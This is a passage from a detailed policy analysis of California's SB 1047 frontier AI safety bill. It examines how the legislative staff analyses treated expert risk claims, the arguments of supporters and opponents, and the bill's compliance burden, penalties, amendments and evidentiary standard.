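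Sponsors may also have influenced the findings. In the February press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that the state had "an essential role to play" in recognising AI's benefits and avoiding its "most severe risks", while making innovation accessible to academic researchers and startups. Clause (d) of the findings contains almost the same sentence. Calvin may have been paraphrasing the bill, or his organisation may have helped write the clause, which would be normal for a sponsor.

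### One survey of sources in two analyses

Sharp and Tosney introduced their section on risk with the words "According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's comprehensive analysis" and then reprinted about five pages of that analysis almost unchanged, from the Asilomar conference to the think-tank report. They said they wanted to avoid "retreading ground" and to concentrate on their amendments.

Sharp and Tosney improved the references by adding notes for the Asilomar Principles, the NIST framework and TechEquity's principles, which the Senate consultant had left without any. They also lost the note for the think-tank report and introduced a new error. The Senate consultant had written that the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights "more recently" than the NIST framework, but the Blueprint came out in October 2022 and the framework in January 2023. Sharp and Tosney kept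 the phrase and dated the Blueprint to October 2023, which made the wrong order look right, although the web address in their footnote includes "2022/10".

The Senate consultant's sentence about who met at Asilomar, and why, comes almost word for word from the Legislature's 2018 resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the same list of professions in its analysis of a later, nearly identical resolution. Wiener's statement in both analyses comes, with slight changes, from his February press release. He had amended the bill six times by the time Assembly members read the statement in June.

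Apart from "A Right to Warn", the Assembly consultants added no new source on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. They reused text from the Senate's analysis, with clear attribution. This was a sensible way to save time, and members of the Assembly had no particular reason to have read the original. But one purpose of sending a bill through two houses is to have different people examine it, and the two analyses amount to one review of the evidence of danger. The errors in the Senate's descriptions of the Asilomar Principles and the extinction statement went uncorrected.

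### The missing dissenters

Neither analysis quotes a researcher who thought the fears were exaggerated. The Senate consultant called Hinton "the godfather of AI" and Bengio "the other godfather", but the nickname usually covers three people. Thai PBS World reported that "two of the three" had signed the extinction statement. The third, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024. He had publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity with extinction.

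LeCun worked for a company that the bill would probably have covered, so the consultant could reasonably have treated his opinion with caution. But the analysis relies on executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had the same conflict of interest.

In the Senate analysis's extract from the *Washington Post*, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the public sector was "significantly lagging" behind industry in resources and talent. The consultant used the article to support CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster. In August, Li became one of the bill's best-known critics. Brice quotes her warning that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially smaller developers. That week, academics from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford also wrote in opposition, according to CalChamber (2024), the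 news service of the business group that led the opposing coalition.

Li published her article in August, so the consultant couldn't have quoted it in March. Li's warning, as Brice quotes it, was also about the bill's effect on developers, and she could have held that view while agreeing with Hinton about the danger. Consultants work largely from the letters they receive, and the nine registered opponents in the Senate analysis were all business or trade groups, not researchers.

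Still, LeCun's views were easy to find in 2023, and leaving them out distorted the debate. In the Senate analysis, eminent scientists warn of danger and a trade association denies it, so a member could easily have concluded that only people with money at stake disagreed with the scientists. In an August letter to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, House Science Committee Democrats reported "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" over its scope and definitions, and concluded that there was not enough evidence for such a restrictive law. They opposed the bill, but they had identified a dispute among specialists that neither committee's staff had mentioned.

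### How much time staff had

The Senate consultant had nine days to analyse a new version of a complicated bill, negotiate a definition of AI and produce 38 pages. Wiener amended the bill on 20 March, the web citations in the analysis are current as of 26 March, and BillSponsor dates the finished document to 29 March. Sharp and Tosney had 12 days between the June amendments and their own analysis, and they rewrote much of the bill in that time.

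Both committees handle bills on many subjects, and their consultants, who are not specialists, explain those bills to members who aren't specialists either. They can't reasonably be expected to run experiments or settle a scientific argument, so relying on prominent people is a natural shortcut. The Senate consultant was much more careful in analyzing the bill's legal issues than in discussing risk.

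The deadlines do less to excuse what the consultants left out. The RAND and OpenAI experiments on biological weapons had been free online since January. The survey of researchers was in Wiener's press release, which was also the source of the endorsements. The consultants could have told members in one more sentence that the open letters showed how worried some experts were, and that nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability.

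A year later, staff had better material than open letters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) opens with the expert working group that Newsom convened after his veto, and the committee's consultant could draw on a report commissioned for the purpose.

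## How the analyses reported and judged supporters' and opponents' arguments

The open letters were about AI in general, but the letters that organisations sent to the two committees were about the bill, so staff could check most of their claims against its text. A consultant can quote an argument from these letters, answer it, or amend the bill because of it, and may do any one of these without the others. Quoting an argument only informs members that somebody made it, without committing the consultant to a view as an answer would. An amendment can change the law even if the consultant never mentions in the analysis whose complaint it addresses.

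| Argument | Made by | Senate Judiciary, April | Assembly Privacy, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must certify safety before they can test for it | Opponents | Quoted and rejected | Quoted with approval; exemption deleted |
| The shutdown duty hinders open-source release | Opponents | Not quoted | Quoted; definition narrowed |
| Rules on "derivative" models favour incumbents | Opponents | Quoted, with a reply from Wiener | Quoted without reply |
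| The bill conflicts with federal work | Opponents | Quoted; partly answered elsewhere | One clause quoted |
| Developers must follow guidance nobody has defined | Opponents | Quoted and partly accepted | Not quoted; duty softened |
| Outsiders should audit developers | Supporters | Quoted and endorsed | Not quoted; audits made mandatory |

### Where each committee put the letters

The consultant for the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) went through the bill topic by topic and placed most of the letters under the relevant topics. On the definition of a covered model, for instance, the consultant presented the provision, Wiener's reason for it, and the industry coalition's objection, then said the definition was unclear. The analysis has six passages from opponents, four in the topic-by-topic discussion and two in the later section on stakeholders. The consultant rejected two of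 the six, the catch-22 argument and the "no basis in reality" claim, and partly accepted two others.

Sharp and Tosney, writing for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), used two passages from the California Chamber of Commerce to explain their amendments. They put the remaining arguments in closing sections headed "arguments in support" and "arguments in opposition", which contain five extracts and no comment. They gave their own opinion earlier, on the second page, where they wrote that the bill had generated "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and that, to set the record straight, its requirements "are not onerous."

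They gave three reasons for it. The bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, its risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do, and developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The last reason depended on amendments that Sharp and Tosney had just drafted. Under the 5 June version, a full shutdown also covered copies on machines run by computing cluster operators, with an obscure exception for some licences. Critics who worried about this had not necessarily misunderstood the bill, since that was the version in print.

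The Senate consultant took a different tone, calling concerns about workability and clarity "important to engage with" and repeatedly mentioning Wiener's promises to keep revising the text. One likely reason is that the consultant was reviewing somebody else's draft, while Sharp and Tosney were defending one they had largely rewritten.

### The catch-22

In its letter of 26 March, the coalition argued that the bill would prevent anyone from training a covered model (CalChamber, 2024). It said a developer has to train a model in a controlled environment and test it to learn whether it has a hazardous capability, but the bill did not let developers begin training until they had made a positive safety determination. The coalition said this left developers in "a perpetual catch-22".

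The Senate consultant replied that this misread the bill. Before training, a developer had to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination", and the answer could be no. It would then put safeguards in place, train the model, test it and try again. The consultant expected most developers to answer no at first because of how powerful the models might be.

Amendments later in April renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and made the pre-training assessment optional. The table compares the version the Senate committee reviewed with the version in print when the Assembly committee took up the bill.

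| | March text | 5 June text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Before training** | The developer must determine whether it can make the determination | The developer "may determine whether" the model qualifies |
| **Standard** | The developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The developer can give "reasonable assurance" that there is none, which does not mean full certainty |
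| **If the answer is no** | Train with safeguards | Train with safeguards |
| **After training** | Test, and try again | Test, and try again |

The coalition's next letter, dated 8 May and published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association that signed it, left out the catch-22 passage. The coalition called the change from mandatory to permissive "a distinction without a difference", because a developer without an exemption had to meet the same requirements as before. This described the duties fairly, but the coalition also conceded the Senate consultant's point, since a developer can only have duties during training if it is allowed to train.

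By June the argument had reappeared, reworded to fit the new terms. Sharp and Tosney quoted it to explain why the exemption "puts developers in an impossible position", but did not mention that the Senate consultant had rejected the same argument.

The Senate consultant was right that, under the March text, lacking a determination did not prevent a developer from training a model. This argument was even stronger in June, when developers no longer had to make the assessment in advance. Sharp and Tosney were wrong to endorse the claim that a developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made".

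The coalition was right on the narrower point that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. Under the June text, a developer could qualify for the exemption before training by predicting that its new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than a model already accepted as safe. Few companies would spend $100 million to train such a model, so the exemption before training was close to useless, as the Senate consultant had more or less predicted. Chamber of Progress made this better argument in its letter of 11 March, writing that a positive safety determination looked effectively impossible before a model's capabilities could be known. Neither committee's staff quoted that passage.

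Both sides also overlooked the provision that came closest to a real catch-22. Separately from the exemption, the bill barred developers from training a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This could have stopped a training run, and the developer would have had to judge the risk before there was a model to test. The Senate consultant listed the provision in the bill summary but left it out of the reply to the coalition.

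The June amendments replaced that bar with a duty to take reasonable measures against such risks, and kept a prohibition only on using or releasing a dangerous model. Sharp and Tosney did not mention this change in their explanation of the amendments. The change probably did more to address the coalition's complaint than deleting the exemption did.

In any case, deleting the exemption was an odd way for the committee to answer the coalition's complaint that developers could not obtain it, since deletion made it unavailable to everyone. Developers mainly lost the chance to qualify after training, when a good test result would have released them from most later duties. The catch-22 argument does not apply to that route. Sharp and Tosney's other reason, that a bill built on a compute threshold should not exempt some of the models above it, at least does.

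Opponents continued to describe the limited duty exemption as a requirement, although it was a way for developers to avoid the bill's duties. The day after the Senate hearing, CalChamber (2024) reported that the bill would require developers to make a positive safety determination before training. It repeated this on 9 August, seven weeks after the Assembly committee had voted to delete the exemption. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* likewise presents the certification as mandatory for anyone developing a covered model. The first objection in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* is to the exemption, which the signatories describe as a requirement to guarantee that nobody can misuse a model.

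The coalition's position shifted in late August. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), an appeal to Assembly members before their vote, lists "the timing of training" among the concerns that amendments had touched on.

### Full shutdown and open-source models

The bill defined an open-source model as one that anyone can freely obtain, modify and pass on. The coalition argued in its March letter that developers could not easily release open-source models if they had to build in a full shutdown and might be liable for uses they did not control. The Senate consultant did not quote this objection, but the Senate analysis describes the required "kill switch" as one that stops a model "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices". The consultant did not point out that a developer cannot do this once the model is on thousands of strangers' computers.

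In June, Sharp and Tosney quoted the coalition's complaint that recent attempts to narrow the shutdown duty were hard to interpret. The exception then in the bill was indeed hard to follow. It covered models supplied under a licence that the licensor had not granted "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not separately negotiated, which seems to mean a licence that anyone can accept. The amendments dropped the exception and limited the duty to training, the covered model itself, and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Sharp and Tosney added that a developer could build the shutdown into its hardware instead of into the model.

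This argument had the most direct effect of any the opponents made. Staff quoted it, agreed with it and changed the bill, but they acted on only half of it. In the quoted passage, opponents also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and the amended bill still prohibited release if a *derivative* posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that has published its model for download can't block a suspicious user, as it could if it offered the model through its own website. Sharp and Tosney were right about kill switches when they wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", but they didn't address the rule on derivatives.

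The coalition's statements reflect the difference. In the June extract, it acknowledged "important steps in responding to the open-source community". After the veto, CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that liability in the bill "effectively foreclosed open-sourcing large models". Both statements can be true if the steps dealt with shutdown and the remaining problem was liability.

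### Incumbents and derivative models

Chamber of Progress also objected to the bill's effect on competition. Under the bill, a company that modified someone else's covered model had few duties of its own, while a company that trained a new covered model from scratch had all of them. The association wrote that this difference could not be justified and predicted that it would lead to fewer new models and entrench the firms that already had large ones.

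One justification is that most of a model's capability comes from its original training, so the original developer is usually best placed to test it. That developer also remained responsible for modified copies, so the incumbents had duties for their customers' versions and gained little privilege. Still, the association had identified a real incentive for a startup with enough money to train a covered model to build on a rival's instead, since that would have involved less legal work.

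The Senate consultant followed the argument with a reply from Wiener, who said that only "a very small handful" of developers would have duties and that the vast majority of startups would have none. This reply addresses concerns about ordinary startups well, but the association was worried about the few that might want to compete with the leading developers.

The consultant had printed the opposite view earlier, in the fourteen pages of comment between the bill's core duties and this exchange. Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and that the bill would help small firms by requiring transparent prices and banning price discrimination. Both organisations claimed to speak for startups. The consultant did not compare the two claims, though members needed that comparison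 to judge how the bill would affect competition.

In June, Sharp and Tosney reprinted the first paragraph of Chamber of Progress's argument at the end of their analysis, without comment. The paragraph matches the association's letter of 11 March word for word. They had also found a bigger problem with derivatives. The bill as then written did not require a derivative to belong to someone other than the original developer, so a company could train a model, copy it to other hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt from most of the rules. This loophole would have helped an incumbent far more than anything the association described. The amendments closed it by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. A company that lightly modified another firm's model still had few duties, so the incentive the association had identified remained.

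### Federal rules and a patchwork of states

The coalition pointed out that President Biden's executive order already required developers to report on their largest models and that NIST was working on guidelines for testing them. It argued that California would confuse developers by adding its own concepts, such as "hazardous capability", and that a patchwork of state laws would undermine the federal work. It also called SB 1047 more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law.

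The Senate consultant quoted this argument at length in the stakeholder section but did not reply to it there, though parts of a reply appear earlier in the analysis. The consultant described the bill's duties as "generally aligned" with the focus of the executive order and noted that seven large companies had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023. Wiener said that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt.

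Wiener's point is the best of these. Two measures can address the same subject and still conflict in their details. But a state that waits for Congress may wait indefinitely, and a later president can revoke an executive order, as President Trump did with this one.

Supporters and opponents both cited the companies' promises. After the Assembly's vote, Senator Wiener's office called the bill "a light touch" that turned existing commitments into law. In the August floor alert, the coalition cited the same commitments as evidence that a national approach was under way. Wiener's description understates the difference between a promise a company can drop and a duty the Attorney General can enforce, and the coalition's argument ignores it.

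Sharp and Tosney gave members even less on this subject and did not discuss whether a state should act alone. Their extract from the coalition briefly mentions "inconsistencies with federal regulations", and their synopsis asserts that the required assessments broadly match national and international guidelines.

Members of Congress joined the argument only after both policy committees had voted. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee with jurisdiction over AI, sent Wiener a letter dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter when it wrote to Newsom about the bill.

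A related complaint had more success than the general one. The March text required developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included best practices that experts "commonly or generally recognized". The coalition objected that nobody could tell what this covered, and asked the state to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. The Senate consultant said the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field was still changing, but agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague". In June the Assembly committee's amendments deleted the term and instead required developers to "consider" applicable guidance from the state's new division, NIST and other reputable bodies. Sharp and Tosney did not quote the objection or explain the change.

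### Third-party audits

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but also wanted changes. In its letter to the Senate committee, it objected that the bill only recommended outside audits "as appropriate", and wrote that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed either audits by the Frontier Model Division or compulsory audits by firms certified by the division. The Senate consultant agreed that independent audits "may be critical".

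The version in print in June still had only an optional process for accrediting auditors. The Assembly committee's amendments made audits compulsory from 2028, when a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This requirement is close to the institute's second proposal. Sharp and Tosney described the change in one paragraph without giving a reason for it, so members had to look in the Senate's April analysis for the argument for audits.

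The amendment also complicates the claim in their synopsis that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". Strictly, the claim was correct, because no official would have approved individual models. But a company could not have released a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. A critic could reasonably call that something like a licence, and the synopsis would have been more helpful if it had explained the difference.

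The institute had also warned that private donations to CalCompute could give large AI companies influence over the project. The Senate consultant agreed and suggested stronger safeguards, but the June text still allowed private donations.

### Who registered a position

Each analysis ends with lists of organisations that took a position. In April, 41 supported the bill and nine opposed it. In June, 39 supported it and 19 opposed it. Two more would support the bill if the committee amended it, and another two would oppose it unless the committee did.

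The two lists of supporters are nearly the same, with thirty-six names on both. Five names, including the Future of Life Institute, appear only on the first list, and three appear only on the second: the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. An organisation missing from the second list may simply not have written to the second committee.

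Most supporters were AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research, student and training groups such as MIT AI Alignment, small technology companies, or investors. The Senate consultant wrote in the summary that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, but the April list of supporters has only one labour organisation, a district council of iron workers.

The nine opponents in April were all trade or business associations. Eight of them had signed CalChamber's letter of 26 March, so the nine names represented two letters. All nine opposed the bill again in June. The ten new opponents included small-business and consumer-technology groups, but also associations of title insurers, fuel retailers and traffic-barricade firms.

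These lists show which groups had organised by a given date, not what experts thought, because any organisation that writes in is listed, whatever it knows about the subject. A Harvard student group counts the same as a union council, and a barricade association the same as a software association. Many of the supporters existed because their founders were already worried about AI, while much of the opposition came from groups whose job is to resist costs for business. No company that was then training the largest models appears under its own name on either side, though several belonged to trade associations that opposed the bill.

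The lists also left out some people who wrote in. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group, reports that it and representatives of eight organisations sent a letter for the legislative record on 14 June, four days before the Assembly hearing. The group is not on the June list, perhaps because its letter arrived too late.

### Arguments that members did not read

The coalition's March letter, dated a week before the hearing, ends its case against the bill's details with five bullet points, on open-source development, incident reporting, computing clusters, the new state division and penalties. The Senate consultant quoted none of them, though some were specific enough to be useful.

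The coalition pointed out that the bill required developers to report when a model engaged in a sustained sequence of "unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, but didn't define "unsafe". It also asked who "operates" a computing cluster when one company owns the machines, another owns the software, and a third owns the running copy of that software. The Senate consultant's half-page discussion of cluster operators' duties included Wiener's explanation but no objection.

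One of these complaints seems to have led to an amendment, though neither analysis mentions the complaint. The coalition had objected that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to use a cluster to "deploy" a covered model. The June amendments changed "deploy" to "train", which is easier to judge from the amount of computing a customer buys. The coalition still quoted the old wording in its August floor alert.

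Both analyses omit an argument about safety that the coalition made in March. It said the bill would hold back AI technologies that could protect Californians from dangerous models built elsewhere. The coalition gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to see how a safety protocol would have that effect. But the argument raised the question of whether a state law could reduce a danger that might come from another country, and both consultants ignored that question.

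The other argument appears in a coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a think tank, published in June. Its signatories wrote that open-source AI had played an essential role in safety research and in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. If the bill discouraged companies from releasing their largest models openly, researchers outside those companies would have less to study. This objection is harder to dismiss than complaints about cost because it is based on concern for safety and doubt about whether the bill would serve it.

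Sharp and Tosney also left out the changes that four groups wanted, though these groups' advice might have been the most practical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which campaign on digital rights and privacy, would have supported the bill if it were changed. BSA, a software trade association, and California Life Sciences would have dropped their opposition in return for changes. The analysis gives only the four groups' names and positions.

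## Claims about burden, public cost and liability

In their analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Sharp and Tosney claimed that SB 1047 was not onerous, based partly on its $100 million test and partly on "procedures these developers already claim to implement". They added that startups training large models would not face "exorbitant costs". They did not estimate how many developers the bill would cover or what compliance would cost each one, and they cited no source for the existing procedures.

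In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant cited Sam Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate and a White House fact sheet on promises that seven companies made in July 2023.

### What the companies had promised

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table compares their main safety promises with the closest duties in the enrolled bill.

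| Promise of July 2023 | Closest duty in the enrolled bill | What the bill added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models before release, partly through independent experts | Assess whether the model could cause a critical harm | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before release | Prevent theft and misuse, starting before training | Defences suited to skilled, well-funded attackers |
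| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | Publish the safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | A yearly statement to the Attorney General, signed by a senior officer |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Report safety incidents to the Attorney General | A 72-hour deadline |
| None | Be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The whole duty |

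The staff's claim is therefore fair for testing and security but wrong for shutdown and annual audits. The promises were also similar in scope to the bill, since most applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

The companies said that they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. This supports the staff's case more than the list of commitments does, because it shows that the companies expected regulation. But they had not agreed to any particular law, let alone a state one.

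Altman told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. He also proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences, which is heavier regulation than anything in SB 1047. The Senate consultant used the testimony to show that testing before release was vital, and it supports that claim. It is weak evidence that the burden would be light, because Altman described only one company's practice and did not say what the same tests would cost under legal supervision. By August 2024 OpenAI was arguing against the bill, and Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI predicted in a letter that companies would leave California if the bill passed.

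### From a promise to an enforceable duty

A company that tests its models voluntarily decides for itself how much testing is enough. If it promises outside testing, gives the testers a week, and releases the model on schedule, it has kept its promise. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that a week fell short of reasonable care, and a judge might have agreed after hearing that competitors allowed two months.

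The enrolled text of SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how its protocol and adherence compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not be sure that following industry practice would protect it. The March text had given firmer protection to a developer that wrongly certified its model as safe in good faith. The developer counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. The enrolled text contained neither this protection nor the exemption it belonged to.

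Developers already faced some of this legal risk. Under California's general negligence rule, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant listed as existing law, a person injured by a careless developer could already sue. SB 1047 did not change that rule. It added specific duties, penalties, and authority for the Attorney General to go to court before anyone was hurt.

The June text capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The enrolled text kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of computing power. That works out to maximum penalties of $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest covered model, and $100 million and then $300 million for a model with $1 billion in computing costs. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. After a cyberattack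 that cost $500 million, damages would have mattered far more than a $10 million penalty.

Sharp and Tosney wrote that the bill prohibited the use of models "only in extreme cases". That describes the ban on release, but the penalties applied more widely. Under the enrolled text, a violation that injured one person or damaged any property could bring the full penalty. If a developer's poor security let a thief copy a covered model and use it to steal $1 million, the loss would have been far below the threshold for a critical harm, but the developer could still have owed millions.

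The enrolled text voided any contract clause that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It also allowed courts to disregard a corporate structure that the developer had unreasonably designed to avoid liability.

 

If the companies were already doing everything the bill required, the law would have cost them little and changed little. Its benefit would have come mostly from companies that would otherwise have done less than it required, and they would have had to spend money to comply. The staff's evidence shows that the duties were feasible, but not how much they would cost or how much legal risk they would create.

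The bill also required operators of computing clusters to identify large customers, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down a customer's training run. This applied to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so such a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them, or fewer at lower precision. Very few operators had that many. Operators also faced smaller penalties than developers, with maximums of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

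### The cost to the state

The Assembly privacy committee's analysis has no cost estimate. The texts of the appropriations committees' three analyses were unavailable, so the Senate committee's figures are missing here and the one Assembly figure is secondhand. California Insider reports that Assembly Appropriations staff estimated the cost at up to $10 million a year. The cost could be higher depending on how many people the state needed to oversee the new rules, and court costs would vary with the amount of litigation. The article does not break down the total among the Frontier Model Division, the Attorney General and CalCompute.

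The estimate was soon out of date. Staff published it on 5 August, when the bill still included the division, but the committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that removed the division.

Removing the division from the bill also changed who would pay. The earlier text required the division to charge fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If five developers had shared the whole $10 million, each would have paid $2 million a year, or 2 per cent of the $100 million minimum computing cost of one covered model. The enrolled text has no such fees, so taxpayers would have paid for the state's remaining, smaller role.

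The Assembly Appropriations analysis of SB 53, published by the California Legislature in 2025, put the Department of Justice's enforcement costs in the low millions of dollars a year. SB 53 was a different bill, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of enforcing SB 1047.

CalCompute, the proposed computing cluster, could have become the most expensive part of SB 1047, but its cost was unknown when members voted. The July version required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster. The enrolled text required only a plan from a 14-member consortium by 1 January 2026, and only if a future budget funded it. The plan had to include the cost of building and maintaining the cluster and suggest ways to fund it. Planning first made sense because nobody could price the cluster before deciding its size.

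### The Assembly Judiciary analysis

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's July analysis was also unavailable, and California Insider quotes only a few sentences from it. The consultants wrote that AI's rapid progress brings "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges". They warned that highly trained models can behave unpredictably and can attract people who want to misuse them. With so much at stake, they wrote, this unpredictability "underscores the necessity for stringent oversight and safety protocols". They also wrote that powerful tools could make it easier for malicious people to carry out sophisticated attacks.

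The article cites no source for any of these statements, and it doesn't report what the consultants wrote about liability or whistleblowers.

The unpredictability of models is a reasonable argument for making developers test them and be able to turn them off. It is a weaker argument for making developers pay for harm afterwards, because negligence usually depends on what a careful person could have foreseen. A developer might argue in its defence that nobody could have expected the model's behaviour. The Attorney General's best reply would be that the developer knew its models were unpredictable and released this one anyway.

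Y Combinator, which invests in startups, also objected on behalf of dozens of AI businesses. Its main concern, which California Insider quotes from the legislative analyses, was that the bill placed liability on developers and not on the people who misused their models. Health care and life science groups worried that suddenly shutting down an AI system could harm patients, and they asked for an exemption. They did not get one, but the enrolled bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which included systems essential to public health.

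In June, Wiener promised to rework enforcement and whistleblower protection with the Judiciary Committee. The results appear in the 3 July version, printed the day after the committee's hearing and summarised in *Scott Wiener*, Plural Policy's bill-tracking page. The June version protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the rules. The July version also covered contractors and subcontractors and let workers go to the Labor Commissioner. It protected workers who had reasonable cause to believe that a covered model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company was following the law.

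The enrolled text went further by requiring developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who used it, and share the reports with uninvolved directors at least quarterly. It also counted unpaid advisers who assessed a model's risks as employees. These provisions were close to what "A Right to Warn" had requested. They also created new administrative work, which the June claim of a light burden could not have reflected.

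### The August amendments

Waters (2024), in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, reported that the bill left Assembly Appropriations with significant changes. It was amended again on 22 August. Letters from AI companies helped prompt the changes. According to Fortune, Wiener amended the bill in response to industry criticism but did not concede every point.

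The floor analyses were unavailable, so the reasons they gave for the amendments are unknown here, as is whether they described the danger more or less strongly than the earlier analyses. The amendments themselves are clear from the bill.

| | Version of 3 July | Enrolled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Main oversight body** | Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board | Government Operations Agency, with a board to approve its rules |
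| **Who receives developers' reports** | The division | The Attorney General |
| **Annual filing** | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| **Who can sue** | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General |
| **Outside audits begin** | 2028 | 2026 |

The standard that developers had to meet also changed. The June text required a safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerously risky model, while the enrolled text required "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. This shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct, so a company that had taken every sensible precaution and still had doubts was better placed under the final wording. But the enrolled text still banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful its developer had been.

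The enrolled text also limited the large penalties to violations from 2026 onward that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a required test would not have owed 10 per cent of its computing costs if no harm or imminent threat resulted, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the test. This made the bill less punitive and kept the state's power to act early, though a company might reasonably have worried less about a court order than about a fine.

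Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. The enrolled text does not fully match that explanation, because it sets no specific penalty for a false statement of compliance that causes no harm or imminent threat. It seems to leave such cases to court orders and existing laws on misleading business statements.

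The main effect of removing the division was a loss of expertise. Under the June text, it would have reviewed developers' certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General would have received the reports, but no state body would have had the job of explaining what the test results meant. Wiener's office argued that enforcement had always belonged to the Attorney General, which was true of lawsuits but not of this technical review. Starting the annual audits earlier would have made up for some of the loss, since the auditor would have reported any violations it found.

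The board stayed in the bill and grew from five members to nine. It was to include experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, two academics, and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would probably have kept employees of the largest developers out of the industry seat. SB 1047 placed the board inside the existing Government Operations Agency and left the agency to write the rules. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of SB 53 therefore overstates the board's size and independence when it calls it "a new state agency".

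## How much evidence is enough: the veto and the law that followed

Whether the bill's duties were justified depends partly on how sure a legislature must be of a danger before it acts. Under an anticipatory standard, lawmakers may act on a credible forecast, because proof may come too late to be useful. Under a demonstrated standard, they wait until someone has measured the risk in a test or observed it in the world. For example, a town uses the anticipatory standard if it builds a flood wall because engineers predict higher rivers, and the demonstrated standard if it waits until after its first flood.

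The anticipatory standard makes most sense when the harm would be hard to reverse and the precaution imposes little burden. The staff analyses of SB 1047 relied on this standard. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked for evidence closer to demonstrated risk, though he accepted part of the case for acting early.

### The argument for acting early

Both policy analyses end their survey of AI risk with the same paragraph by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. It comes from Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant introduced it by conceding that the future was unclear but calling the need to respond now "evident". Scharre's argument has five premises:

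1. If current trends continue, AI systems will become vastly more powerful.
2. Only a few companies will have the most advanced systems at first, but the systems may spread quickly.
3. AI develops faster than governments make policy.
4. It is difficult to predict what a new system will be able to do on a specific task.
5. A government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late.

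He concluded that policymakers should start building a regulatory framework at once.

The paragraph does not show that more powerful systems will be dangerous. Scharre addressed that elsewhere, writing that the largest language models could already find flaws in computer code and supply scientific knowledge that might help with a chemical or biological attack. The difficulty of predicting capabilities gives lawmakers a good reason to require tests, but it also makes it harder to decide in advance which models to restrict.

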